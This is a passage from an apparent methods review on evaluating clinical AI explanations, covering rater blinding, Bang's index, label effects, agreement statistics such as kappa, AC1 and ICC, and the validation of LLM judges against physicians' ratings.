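Reference lists pose the same problem. Gandini and colleagues left them out, which made the five products harder to recognise. One of them, Perplexity, is a search tool that links to its sources. A doctor choosing between products might value those links, but the experts could not take them into account.

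A useful rule is to remove features that come from the language model's default style and keep those that come from the system's architecture. A greeting at the top of an explanation is default style, so cutting it loses nothing. A chart that an agent made to test a diagnosis comes from the architecture, so it should stay. Length is harder to classify.

If the rule gives no clear answer, the team can have one group of raters score the original explanations and another group score standardised versions. If the multi-agent design leads by 0.4 points with its charts and by 0.1 without them, the charts account for about 0.3 points of its lead. That difference may include both the charts' real value to the reader and favouritism from raters who recognised the design, and this comparison cannot separate the two. The team could also insert the same charts into both designs' explanations, which makes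 recognition harder but limits the test to the quality of the text.

A separate language model could also rewrite every explanation in one style. This would hide many clues about which system wrote it, but the rewriting model might fill a gap in a weak argument or drop an important caveat from a strong one, so raters would partly be grading the rewriting.

### Blinding in the emergency experiment

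Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues did much more than change the layout in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, April 2026). One experiment used the records of 76 patients from a Boston hospital's emergency department. Two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, and two senior physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three stages: on arrival, after the emergency physician's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care.

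Doctors and language models write such lists differently. A doctor may write "PE" where a model writes "pulmonary embolism", a clot in the lung. Brodeur and colleagues explain in the preprint that they removed these differences by extracting the diagnoses from each response with a simple program and spelling out the abbreviations with a language model. This produced ranked lists of at most five diagnoses. An emergency physician compared 100 of the lists with the originals and found one in which the process had replaced the diagnoses with follow-up tests. The team corrected it. If the unchecked lists had the same error rate, about eight more were wrong.

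Two other senior physicians scored the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often a list scored 4 or 5, meaning it included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

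Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission, when more information was available. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a blinded second opinion, not to make decisions in real time.

The team could blind the lists so thoroughly because it was testing only whether they contained the right diagnosis. The process removed all the reasoning, so it would not work for comparing the interpretive quality of explanations.

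### Counting the raters' guesses

To find out whether blinding worked, researchers can ask raters to guess the source of each text and allow "can't tell" as an answer. Bang's index, which statisticians developed for drug trials, summarises the guesses:

Bang's index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all guesses, including "can't tell"

The index is 1 if every guess is correct and −1 if every guess is incorrect. It is 0 if everyone answers "can't tell" or if correct and incorrect guesses balance, as they should when raters guess at random.

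In the emergency experiment, both raters guessed whether each list came from a human or an AI. Brodeur and colleagues report that one rater was right 15.2% of the time and answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time. For the other rater, the figures were 3.1% and 94.4%. The researchers conclude that the blinding succeeded.

This rater's accuracy of 15.2% is far below that of a coin toss only because the rater seldom guessed. The rater made no guess for 83.6% of the lists, and the remaining 1.2% (100 − 15.2 − 83.6) were wrong guesses. There were 912 lists (76 patients × 3 stages × 4 authors), and the published percentages match whole numbers of lists. The counts and indices below are new calculations from those percentages.

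| | Correct | Incorrect | Can't tell | Correct when guessing | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 139 | 11 | 762 | 93% | 0.14 |
| Rater 2 | 28 | 23 | 861 | 55% | 0.01 |

The calculation assumes that 15.2% and 3.1% are shares of all the lists, not just of those on which the rater guessed. They can't be shares of the guesses alone, because Rater 2 guessed only about 51 times. Each guess would then count for about 2%, and no whole number of correct guesses gives 3.1%. The preprint, which covers 79 cases, gives Rater 2's "can't tell" rate as 84.6%, which is probably a misprint, since the other three figures barely changed between the two versions.

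Rater 2's guesses were close to random. Rater 1 seldom guessed but was nearly always right, far more often than chance would explain, so roughly one list in six still contained something that revealed which system wrote it. The index is only 0.14 because the many "can't tell" answers pull it towards zero. A study should therefore report the share of correct guesses alongside the index.

Rater 1's guesses probably do not explain o1's lead. At the patients' arrival, o1 listed the diagnosis or a very close one for nine more patients than Physician 1 did. If the correct guesses were spread evenly, Rater 1 recognised about 12 of o1's lists at that stage and 12 of Physician 1's. To produce the whole lead, prejudice would have had to change the verdict on nine of those 24 lists. Rater 2 would also have had to agree, because the two raters settled their disagreements by discussion. They also scored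 the lists against a known final diagnosis, which leaves less room for personal preference than rating quality does. But both raters helped write the paper, so recalculating the results without the lists that Rater 1 recognised would be a useful check.

Raters who answer "can't tell" may still have a hunch. Some choose that answer whenever they are not certain, and others only when they have no idea. Following up by asking for a best guess and a confidence rating would make cautious and bold raters easier to compare.

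Researchers normally calculate Bang's index separately for each source. A rater who calls every text AI scores 1 on the AI texts and −1 on the human ones, and pooling equal numbers of both gives 0, the same score as random guessing. The published percentages for the emergency experiment combine the human and AI lists, so readers cannot tell whether either rater favoured one answer. Shekar and colleagues report the public's accuracy by source: 50% for doctors' answers, 53% for accurate AI answers and 50% for inaccurate ones, giving indices of 0, 0.06 and 0.

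### When physicians mistake the AI for the human

In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) tested a system called Dr. CaBot on full-length discussions of difficult cases. *The New England Journal of Medicine* has long published a series of such cases, in which an expert physician reasons through the possible diagnoses. CaBot searches the medical literature and writes the same kind of discussion.

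The team built much of the blinding into the system. CaBot receives two published discussions of similar cases as models of style, and its instructions discourage bullet points and closing summaries. The team also refined it on nine other cases, using physicians' feedback, to make it more like the human experts. For the test, they left out cases where the human expert had presented figures or tables.

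Five physicians received CaBot's discussion and the human expert's in random order and had to identify which was which. They assessed 31 pairs, or 62 texts, and named the source correctly for 16 (26%). Buckley and colleagues conclude that physicians could not distinguish CaBot's discussions from the originals.

Random guessing would have produced about 31 correct answers out of 62. A result of 16 means that the physicians noticed a difference between the texts and usually drew the wrong conclusion from it. If they were unsure about one pair, as the paper seems to say, Bang's index is

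(16 − 44) / 62 ≈ −0.45

One physician wrote that CaBot's text had "Human speech patterns, well reasoned, very relevant to history", and that the human expert's text had "AI speech patterns". Physicians consistently misidentified the source, so the two texts must have differed in ways the physicians could detect.

The evidence is weaker than 62 guesses would suggest, because the two guesses in a pair are linked. A physician who mistakes the AI text for the human one must also mistake the human text for the AI one. The physicians made only 31 decisions and got 8 right. Buckley and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 38% for the share of correct guesses. Recalculated from 31 decisions, the interval widens to about 14% to 43%. That still excludes 50%, but with only five physicians, one or two who were firmly mistaken about how AI writes could account for much of the result.

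For 22 of the pairs, the physicians also scored both texts from 1 to 5 on the overall quality of the diagnoses, their justification, the citations and how engaging the text was for learners. CaBot scored higher than the human experts on all four. The physicians mostly mistook CaBot's text for the human one, so any bias towards human work would have raised CaBot's scores. The team could check this by comparing the scores from pairs that physicians identified correctly with those from pairs they got wrong, although 22 pairs would give only a rough answer.

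The physician's comment also shows why guesses about authorship are hard to interpret. The physician treated "well reasoned", a judgement of quality, as evidence of a human author. Similarly, patients in drug trials who feel better may conclude that they received the real drug. A correct guess can therefore come from a real difference in quality rather than a failure of blinding. Asking raters for their reasons helps to distinguish the two, since "it was longer" suggests that blinding failed and "it was more convincing" may not. These questions should come after the scoring, because deciding that a text is AI-written may affect how a rater scores it.

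### A test for two configurations

Asking raters to guess the source works when the choice is between AI and human, because raters know what those two answers mean. Most clinicians don't know how an explanation from a debate differs from one by a single agent, so they might guess at random which configuration wrote a text even if they could easily tell the two kinds of text apart.

A better test comes from food research, where tasters try three samples, two of them identical, and pick the odd one out. After the scoring is finished, the kidney clinic could show each specialist three explanations about three different patients, two from configuration A and one from B, or the other way round. Guessing would be right a third of the time. If a specialist picked the odd one out in 20 of 30 sets, instead of the expected 10, they could clearly tell the configurations apart, even if they couldn't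 name them.

Before recruiting anyone, the team can check whether the format of the explanations reveals which system wrote them. If a simple program can identify the system using only an explanation's length, number of headings and number of figures cited, attentive raters may be able to as well, and the team still has time to change the format.

### Whether a label changes the scores

Blinding is a lot of work, and it would be unnecessary if clinicians gave the same scores when they knew which system wrote each explanation. The results of two studies of physicians seem to conflict on whether they do.

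*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) compared unblinded and blinded ratings of AI answers by five physicians at an Israeli hospital, who asked about their own patients. In the unblinded stage, each physician put five questions to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, and rated the answers. In the blinded stage, each physician submitted five new questions. Researchers ran the same three models, wrote a fourth answer to each question by hand, and gave all four a similar layout, length and style before the physicians rated them. Median satisfaction with the AI answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages, with 75 ratings per stage (p = 0.90).

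The study found no sign of a difference (p = 0.90), but a difference could still exist. The team calculated that 25 matched pairs of ratings would reliably detect a difference of about 0.5 points if the scores varied widely, or about 0.26 if they varied little. The three AI answers per question add some statistical power, but all the ratings come from the same five people. In the knee study, the single agent and the specialist agents differed by only 0.3 points, and a label effect of that size could have gone unnoticed here.

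The two stages differed in more than the label. The questions were new, and the physicians ran the models themselves only in the unblinded stage, where they could ask up to ten questions per case. Being able to steer the conversation might have raised their satisfaction enough to cancel out any drop from knowing that the answer came from an AI.

In a study that later appeared in *NEJM AI*, Shekar and colleagues had physicians rate doctors' and GPT-3's answers to 150 patient questions for accuracy, strength and completeness. The six physicians who did not know the source rated the two kinds of answer about equally, while the three who did know rated the AI answers significantly lower on all three measures.

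This comparison has weaknesses. The blinded and unblinded physicians were different people, so the gap could partly exist because three unblinded doctors had good reasons to dislike GPT-3's answers. The unblinded physicians also rated the AI answers first, as part of an accuracy check, and the doctors' answers later, so they may have looked harder for mistakes in the AI answers. The p-values are extremely small, below one in a billion for accuracy, but they come from a large number of answers and are weak evidence of how other physicians would behave.

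Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Shekar and colleagues measured the gap between ratings of AI and human answers, which appeared when physicians could see the source of each answer. Ben Shitrit and colleagues had no human answers in their unblinded stage, so they could not have found such a gap. Their physicians could compare AI answers only with their own expectations. A doctor may be satisfied with an AI answer when there are no others to compare it with, but rate it lower next to an answer they know a colleague wrote.

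The circumstances also differed. GPT-3 was an early model, and physicians who knew it had written an answer had reason to be suspicious. The Israeli physicians used newer tools to get help with their own difficult cases. In the blinded stage, they knew that a human had written one of the four answers, but not which one. They rated the human answers higher for reliability, new information and clarity, but the difference in overall satisfaction was not significant (p = 0.10).

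A cleaner experiment would give the same physicians the same texts with labels assigned at random. Shekar and colleagues did this with 100 members of the public, who were told that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of the actual source. The label made little difference to most ratings, but participants trusted accurate AI answers more when these were labeled as a doctor's. That label didn't increase trust in inaccurate AI answers.

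A general prejudice against AI should matter less when clinicians compare two configurations of one system, because it lowers both scores by a similar amount. A label such as "reviewed by a panel of specialist agents" could matter much more, since it makes one explanation sound more carefully checked. A team could measure this effect by randomly attaching the label to half of the single agent's explanations. If the labelled half scored higher, the team would know how much of the multi-agent system's lead in an unblinded comparison could come from the label alone.

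### Invented references and satisfied physicians

Ben Shitrit and colleagues also checked the sources cited in the answers. About 65% of o1's citations referred to publications that did not exist, while all of OpenEvidence's were real. The physicians were no less satisfied with o1. Across the AI answers, satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to citation quality, whether or not the physicians knew which system had written the answer.

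The team suggests that physicians trust automated answers too readily. Another explanation is that none of the form's eight items, which included clarity, length and time saved, concerned the references. The physicians also did not use the answers to treat patients, so they had little reason to look anything up.

Blinding cannot correct for invented references, because a rater who does not check references will miss an invented one whatever label the explanation carries. Removing the reference lists, as Gandini and colleagues did, also takes away the raters' chance to notice invented references. A team that removes the lists should have someone other than the raters look up every citation, and should report the results separately from the ratings.

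## How far clinicians agree with one another

Blinding keeps clinicians' opinions of a system out of their scores, but they can still disagree about an explanation. One knee specialist may approve an explanation that another rejects because it recommends exercise but includes no question about falls. If this happens often, a configuration's score depends heavily on who rated it. Researchers summarise such disagreements with agreement statistics, but different statistics can give opposite impressions of the same ratings.

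### One set of verdicts, three statistics

Suppose two clinicians read the same 100 reports and approve or reject each one.

| | Clinician B approves | Clinician B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician A approves | 86 | 6 |
| Clinician A rejects | 6 | 2 |

Percent agreement is the share of reports on which the two give the same verdict, here 86 + 2 out of 100, or 88%. It flatters raters who approve nearly everything, because they would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

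κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if each clinician kept the same approval rate but chose at random which reports to approve. Both clinicians approved 92 reports, so

Pe = 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08 ≈ 0.853

κ = (0.88 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.18 is poor. Statisticians call this combination of high percent agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. It occurs when nearly all the verdicts are the same, because raters would then agree on most cases by chance and could do only slightly better than that.

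Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. With two possible verdicts and an average approval rate of q,

Pe = 2q(1 − q) = 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 ≈ 0.147

AC1 = (0.88 − 0.147) / (1 − 0.147) ≈ 0.86

AC1 assumes that raters guess only on hard reports, and that few reports can be hard if nearly all the verdicts are the same. Kappa doesn't make these assumptions, so when verdicts are that uniform, it attributes far more of the agreement to chance.

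The counts are more informative than any of the three statistics. Each clinician rejected eight reports, but only two of these were the same. Each therefore rejected only 25% of the reports the other rejected, but approved 93% of those the other approved. The two clinicians would give a hospital a consistent answer on whether the reports are mostly acceptable, but largely different lists of which ones to hold back.

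In the knee osteoarthritis study by Ahadian and colleagues, kappa could easily be low even if clinicians agreed often. Clinicians approved 88% of the explanations from A3, the configuration with a triggered debate. Two clinicians with that approval rate would agree on 79% of explanations by chance, so even 85% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.29.

### Statistics for scores and larger panels

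On a five-point scale, ordinary kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights, the most straightforward kind, it is

weighted κ = 1 − (average gap between the two scores) / (average gap expected by chance)

If two raters' scores differ by 0.4 points on average, and would differ by 1.0 on average if shuffled at random, their weighted kappa is 0.6.

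For scores that researchers treat as numbers, the usual choice is the ICC. Call the variance between explanations E, the variance due to some raters being stricter than others R, and everything else N. N includes one clinician's particular reaction to one explanation, as well as plain inconsistency. For a single rater and for the average of k raters, the ICC is

ICC (single) = E / (E + R + N)

ICC (average) = E / (E + (R + N)/k)

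If E is 0.5, R is 0.1 and N is 0.4, the ICC is 0.50 for a single rater and 0.75 for the average of three raters. The clinicians agree equally well in both cases, so a study has to state which ICC it reports.

These formulas measure absolute agreement, which counts differences in strictness as disagreement. Leaving out R gives the ICC for consistency. Consistency is enough when every clinician scores every configuration, since differences in strictness then cancel out. Absolute agreement matters when an explanation has to reach a fixed standard.

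| Statistic | Data it suits |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any categories, alongside another statistic |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, categories such as approve and reject |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered scores |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more raters, categories |
| Gwet's AC1 | Categories, when one answer dominates |
| ICC | Numerical scores from two or more raters |

### Four kappas from one study

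In *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues report agreement between pairs of physicians who scored OpenAI's o1 models and, in the emergency experiment, also scored GPT-4o and doctors.

| What the physicians scored | Scale | Same score | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses for published cases | 0–5 | 120 of 143 (84%) | 0.66 |
| Test plans for published cases | 0–2 | 113 of 130 (87%) | 0.26 |
| R-IDEA, reasoning on simulated cases | 0–10 | 79 of 80 (99%) | 0.89 |
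| Diagnoses for emergency patients | 0–5 | 496 of 911 (54%) | 0.51 |

For the published cases, the physicians agreed slightly more often on test plans than on diagnoses, but kappa was much lower for the test plans. Brodeur and colleagues attribute this to severe class imbalance, since 87.5% of the plans ended up with the top score. That explanation is correct but incomplete, because the physicians also seem to have disagreed about which plans were flawed. Almost every plan scored 1 or 2, and a kappa of about 0.26 would result if both physicians had marked down the same 4 plans and disagreed about another 17.

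Kappa can stay high even when the verdicts are imbalanced. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two senior radiologists independently check 95,582 radiology reports for errors in the text. Only 4.6% of the reports contained one, so the imbalance was greater than for the test plans. Kappa was still 0.783, because the radiologists mostly picked out the same reports. Their overall agreement was 97.9%, and they shared 79.4% of their error findings and 98.9% of their error-free verdicts. Reporting agreement separately for each verdict, as this study does, gives readers detail that a single kappa leaves out.

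The high R-IDEA kappa of 0.89 depends on very few responses, since 78 of the 80 ended up with a perfect 10. If each physician had instead taken a point off a different response, they would still have agreed on 97.5% of the responses, but kappa would have been −0.01. The physicians may well agree closely about flawed reasoning too, but there was almost none in this model's responses for them to score.

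For the emergency patients, the physicians used more of the scale and gave the same score only 54% of the time. According to the Brodeur and colleagues preprint, the same two physicians had already read each patient's full record and agreed on the final diagnosis, an advantage that raters of explanations usually lack. The preprint reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 for these patients without specifying a weighting, but it is probably weighted, like the other three. The scale has only five scores, because it skips 1. If both physicians had used all five equally often, 54% agreement would give an unweighted kappa of only 0.43, and uneven use would normally lower it further. A weighted kappa of 0.51 already includes credit for near misses, so the agreement is moderate at best.

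Many of these disagreements may not have affected the main result, which was how often a list scored 4 or 5, because a 4 from one physician and a 5 from another are treated the same. A figure for agreement on whether a list scored 4 or 5 would have been more useful to readers than one for agreement on the full scale.

### Agreement about explanations

In all four of those tasks, raters compared a response with a known diagnosis, an actual test plan or a detailed checklist. Explanations often have no such reference. Two 2026 studies of explanations report their agreement statistics in different ways.

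In *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model that sorts surgical patients by how ill they are before an operation and can also write a rationale. Two anaesthetists, blinded to the model and its predicted class, read 40 rationales and judged whether each was factually accurate and whether it fitted the principles of the classification. They found no invented details in 86% of their evaluations and judged the reasoning coherent in 91%.

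The anaesthetists agreed on at least 87.5% of the rationales, but kappa ranged from 0.22 to 0.44, while AC1 was 0.85 to 0.87. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the large share of top ratings and report both statistics so that readers can interpret them together.

The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the coherence verdicts. The two anaesthetists rejected a rationale in 7 of their 80 evaluations. The only counts that fit all the figures are one rationale that both rejected and five that only one of them rejected. These counts give the published kappa of 0.22 and AC1 of 0.85. The AC1 suggests very reliable raters, but they agreed on only one of the six rationales that either found incoherent, so a reader can't tell whether the model reasons badly in closer to 1 in 40 rationales or 6 in 40.

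The agreement figures for low back pain are higher. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two models structured descriptions of real outpatients and asked for possible diagnoses with reasons. The team removed bold text, headings and stock phrases from the answers. Three surgeons with 20 to 31 years of experience then scored the reasons from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

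| ICC for absolute agreement | DeepSeek V3.2 | ChatGPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.773 | 0.924 |
| Understanding and reasoning | 0.852 | 0.789 |
| Groundedness (support from the case) | 0.781 | 0.758 |
| Harm | 0.875 | 0.901 |
| Trust and satisfaction | 0.943 | 0.952 |

The main article doesn't state whether these ICCs are for one surgeon's ratings or the average of three surgeons' ratings. The average is plausible because the study used average scores. If so, the range of 0.758 to 0.952 corresponds to about 0.51 to 0.87 for a single surgeon, and one colleague's opinion of an explanation would be much less dependable than it appears from the table.

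It is also tempting to conclude that the surgeons agreed best about trust and worst about groundedness. But the ICC falls when the explanations are similar in quality, just as kappa falls when nearly all the verdicts are the same. ChatGPT's groundedness scores averaged 4.87 and hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Its trust scores had a standard deviation of 0.82. The typical error in a score is

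standard deviation × √(1 − ICC)

which gives 0.15 points for groundedness and 0.18 for trust, if the ICCs are for the average. The surgeons' groundedness scores were therefore slightly more precise, even though their ICC was much lower. A team that dropped groundedness from its form because of the low ICC would be discarding one of its more precise measurements.

### Scoring the same explanation twice

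Two clinicians may disagree because they hold different views, or because neither scores consistently. Researchers have to ask the same clinician to score the same text again to tell these causes apart.

In the radiology study, a language model explained the errors it had found in 300 reports, and three radiologists with 3 to 10 years of experience rated the explanations from 1 to 5. About four months later, they rated 90 of the explanations again in a new random order. Wang and colleagues report that every ICC was above 0.89, both between radiologists and between each radiologist's earlier and later scores. Few raters would remember the score they had given a particular explanation after four months, so the high figures probably reflect stable standards.

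But these explanations were easier to judge than most. Many concerned plain mistakes, such as "left" for "right" or centimetres for millimetres, and a radiologist can check in seconds whether an explanation identifies the mistake. Judgements about borderline findings can be far less consistent. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, an abnormality between harmless and cancerous, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

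With little extra work, a configuration study can measure how consistently each specialist scores. The hypothetical kidney clinic, whose specialists score 80 explanations, could repeat ten of the explanations in a later session under new codes. If a specialist's two scores for the same text typically differ by a full point, an average difference of 0.3 points between that specialist's scores for two configurations is reliable only if it is based on many explanations.

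### Where physicians' disagreements come from

HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of health conversations with model responses. Physicians recorded only whether a response met a written criterion, which might be that it advises emergency care when the symptoms call for it. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each of which is one response judged on one of 34 criteria, and 94% of the cases had exactly two graders.

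The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases. They passed 77% of the responses overall, so two physicians who passed responses at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. These rates give a kappa of roughly 0.36, which is low for a yes-or-no question with a written criterion.

To find out why verdicts varied, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model with a term for each physician and each criterion. Differences in physicians' general strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variance and differences between criteria for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so the disagreement didn't come mainly from a few harsh or lenient graders.

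Borgohain and Mariathas overstate the noise when they attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variance to physicians' differing reactions to particular cases and their inconsistency from one moment to the next. Their model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes real differences between good and bad responses, on which physicians may agree. The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within cases is half the rate at which two graders disagree, so it is about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. By this estimate, disagreement over the same case still accounts for about 60% of the variance.

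The more relevant analyses tried to explain the disagreement directly, with little success.

| Possible explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| Which criterion the physicians applied | Accounts for 3.6–6.9% of the variation in disagreement |
| Medical specialty of the question | None of 300 pairs of specialties differed significantly |
| Value-laden wording in the criterion, plus text length | Explain 1.2% |
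| Length, wording and number of graders | Predict disagreement with an AUC of 0.58 |
| Meaning of the text, as captured by a language model | AUC of 0.485, no better than guessing |
| Missing or ambiguous information in the conversation | Explains 3.4% |

Missing information explains little of the overall disagreement between graders, but its effect is large where it occurs. Other physicians separately labelled some conversations by type of uncertainty. When information was missing or the question was ambiguous, graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases. When the only uncertainty was that medicine has no settled answer, they disagreed in 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty.

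Clinicians may disagree when the record of a patient with a knee problem doesn't say whether the patient takes painkillers. One rater may assume that the patient takes none and accept a low pain score at face value. Another may expect the explanation to include a question about painkillers. Both would accept a cautious answer to a question that research hasn't settled, provided they know the patient's situation.

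Part of the difference may instead come from the type of criteria involved. Criteria about asking for more context had the highest disagreement of any group, at 30.0%, and they tend to apply to conversations where context is missing. The physicians might have disagreed about how much a response should ask regardless of how much information they had. Even so, giving raters the complete record and a clear question takes little effort, and it is the only measure in the analysis with much promise of reducing disagreement.

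Physicians disagreed more about middling responses than about clearly good ones. This is partly true by definition, because Borgohain and Mariathas used the same verdicts to measure both quality and disagreement. When they left the verdict in question out of the quality measure, quality explained about 3% of the variation. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the remaining disagreement reflects stable differences of opinion.

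### Discuss, average or publish the spread

When clinicians score a case differently, the team can average their scores, keep all of them, or have the clinicians discuss the case until they agree on one score.

Discussion works well for resolving disagreements about facts. If only one rater reports that an explanation misquotes the creatinine level, both can check the record. Ma and colleagues set their reference diagnoses this way. Two surgeons independently reviewed 455 patient records, compared their answers, then re-examined every discrepancy together. The team published the surgeons' agreement from before the discussion, which is the only agreement figure that describes independent judgement.

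| What the two surgeons decided | Kappa before discussion |
|---|---|
| Whether the problem was musculoskeletal | 0.914 |
| The main diagnosis | 0.784 |
| The list of other possible diagnoses | 0.607 |

Agreement fell as the questions became more open-ended. The team calculated the figures for the diagnoses using only records where both surgeons had given an answer. If one surgeon considered a patient's problem musculoskeletal and the other did not, that disagreement would lower the 0.914 figure but not necessarily the other two.

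After the discussion, all three decisions look equally certain. The two models earned a point for each of their three alternative diagnoses that matched the surgeons' agreed list, and each averaged about 2 out of 3. It would help to know how each surgeon's original list scored against the agreed one. If the surgeons also averaged about 2, the models did as well as could be expected.

Discussion is riskier for judgements of quality, because a senior or more confident rater may persuade the other without having the better argument. The final score then reflects one opinion while appearing to reflect two. In the emergency experiment, the physicians initially gave different scores to 415 of the 911 lists, so nearly half the final scores were settled by discussion.

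Averaging keeps every rater's opinion and cancels some of the inconsistency, so it suits most items on interpretive quality. However, an average of 3 can come from scores of 3, 3 and 3 or from 1, 3 and 5. If the rater who gave the 1 was the only one to notice that the explanation recommends an anti-inflammatory drug for a patient with failing kidneys, the average makes a dangerous explanation look mediocre. A form can prevent this by including a separate safety question and sending the explanation to the whole panel for review if any rater answers "no".

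The team should also publish the individual scores, or at least the number of explanations on which raters differed by two points or more. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping the full set of labels so that readers can distinguish a system that was wrong from one that gave the same answer as a minority of physicians. When two configurations are compared, the spread of scores may itself be a finding. If clinicians agree that A's explanations are adequate but some love B's and others hate them, equal averages would hide a difference that matters to any hospital choosing between the two.

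### Testing an LLM judge against clinicians

Clinicians' time is expensive, so many teams use an LLM judge and check it against a sample of clinician ratings. Disagreement among the clinicians limits how closely any judge can match those ratings.

If 80 out of 100 physicians would approve an explanation, a judge that approves it will agree with a randomly chosen physician 80% of the time. Two randomly chosen physicians will agree with each other only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A judge can therefore agree with physicians more often than they agree with one another just by giving the majority verdict.

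The HealthBench figures give an upper limit on agreement with individual physicians in real data. Two physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and in those cases a single verdict can match only one of them. The best possible agreement is therefore 77.5% plus half of 22.5%, or about 89%. The realistic limit is lower, because some pairs of physicians agreed by chance and a third physician would have disagreed.

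On these data, GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 as a judge. (Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", on a scale from 0 to 1.) Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore attribute the 0.709 mainly to disagreement among physicians rather than to a failing of the model. GPT-4.1 did match a physician about as well as another physician would. But an ideal judge should usually match a physician better than that, as the 80% and 68% in the example show, so a more capable model might still score higher.

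In the MedHELM evaluation, a jury of several language models agreed with clinicians slightly more than clinicians agreed with one another, with intraclass correlations of 0.47 and 0.43. The jury's lead probably comes from greater consistency rather than better medical judgement. Combining several models also cancels some of their individual errors, an advantage a single clinician doesn't have. A judge that agrees with clinicians on average may still overlook mistakes, since rubric graders can miss errors that researchers plant.

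A more direct test had clinicians and an LLM judge compare the same explanations. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TI-SAE, a method for explaining predictions of death in intensive care. TI-SAE finds recurring patterns inside a prediction model, such as kidney function worsening over several hours, and a language model gives each pattern a clinical label. The alternative method, Integrated Gradients, lists the individual readings that counted most towards the prediction.

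A language model turned both methods' results into short explanations for 50 patients. Four specialists with at least ten years' experience then compared the two explanations for each patient, as did GPT-4o. They judged which explanation better identified clinical concepts, which was more useful for deciding what to do next, and which more accurately conveyed the analysis behind it. They could also call a tie.

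| Preferred TI-SAE / preferred the alternative / tie | Majority of clinicians | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical concepts | 39 / 4 / 7 | 33 / 15 / 2 |
| Usefulness for next steps | 23 / 9 / 18 | 32 / 18 / 0 |
| Accuracy to the analysis | 4 / 4 / 42 | 15 / 11 / 24 |

The clinicians and the judge both preferred TI-SAE on concepts and usefulness and were nearly even on accuracy, but they showed almost no agreement on individual patients. Fleiss' kappa among the clinicians was 0.04 for concepts, 0.18 for usefulness and −0.06 for accuracy. The average kappa between a clinician and the judge for the same measures was −0.03, −0.01 and 0.08.

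Yeo and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in how often the clinicians called ties. On accuracy, one clinician called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie and another called none. They add that when two clinicians both preferred one explanation on concepts, they chose the same one 68% of the time. But all four clinicians chose TI-SAE more often than not on this question. Their individual totals imply they would have matched about 64% of the time by chance, so the 68% is very weak evidence that they agreed about particular patients.

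Clinicians can prefer one method overall but agree little on individual patients, as they did here. If four raters each independently prefer method A for 70% of patients, A is clearly preferred overall, but kappa is zero. This would happen if clinicians liked something that all the TI-SAE explanations shared, and the labels are an obvious candidate. When Yeo and colleagues removed the labels, the LLM judge's preference on concepts shrank from 33–15 to 24–23.

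Low kappa doesn't invalidate the clinicians' preference for TI-SAE on concepts, where the majority vote was 39 to 4, but it does make these votes too unreliable for deciding which patients got a better explanation. The majority vote also loses much of the information on accuracy, where it produced 42 ties even though one clinician had chosen a side every time.

The near-zero kappas between clinicians and the judge are hard to interpret. GPT-4o is an old model by now and may have judged poorly, but a far better model might have scored almost as low, because no judge could have agreed closely with four clinicians who hardly agreed with one another. The match in overall preferences is only slightly more informative. On two questions with a clear winner, a judge choosing at random would match the clinicians on both a quarter of the time.

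A fairer test would use explanations that several clinicians independently gave the same verdict, including enough bad ones. If the judge's verdict contradicts a unanimous panel's, it is probably wrong. When the panel is divided, the team can run the judge several times on the same text to check whether its verdicts are also divided or consistently match one side's.

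## Sample size and statistical analysis

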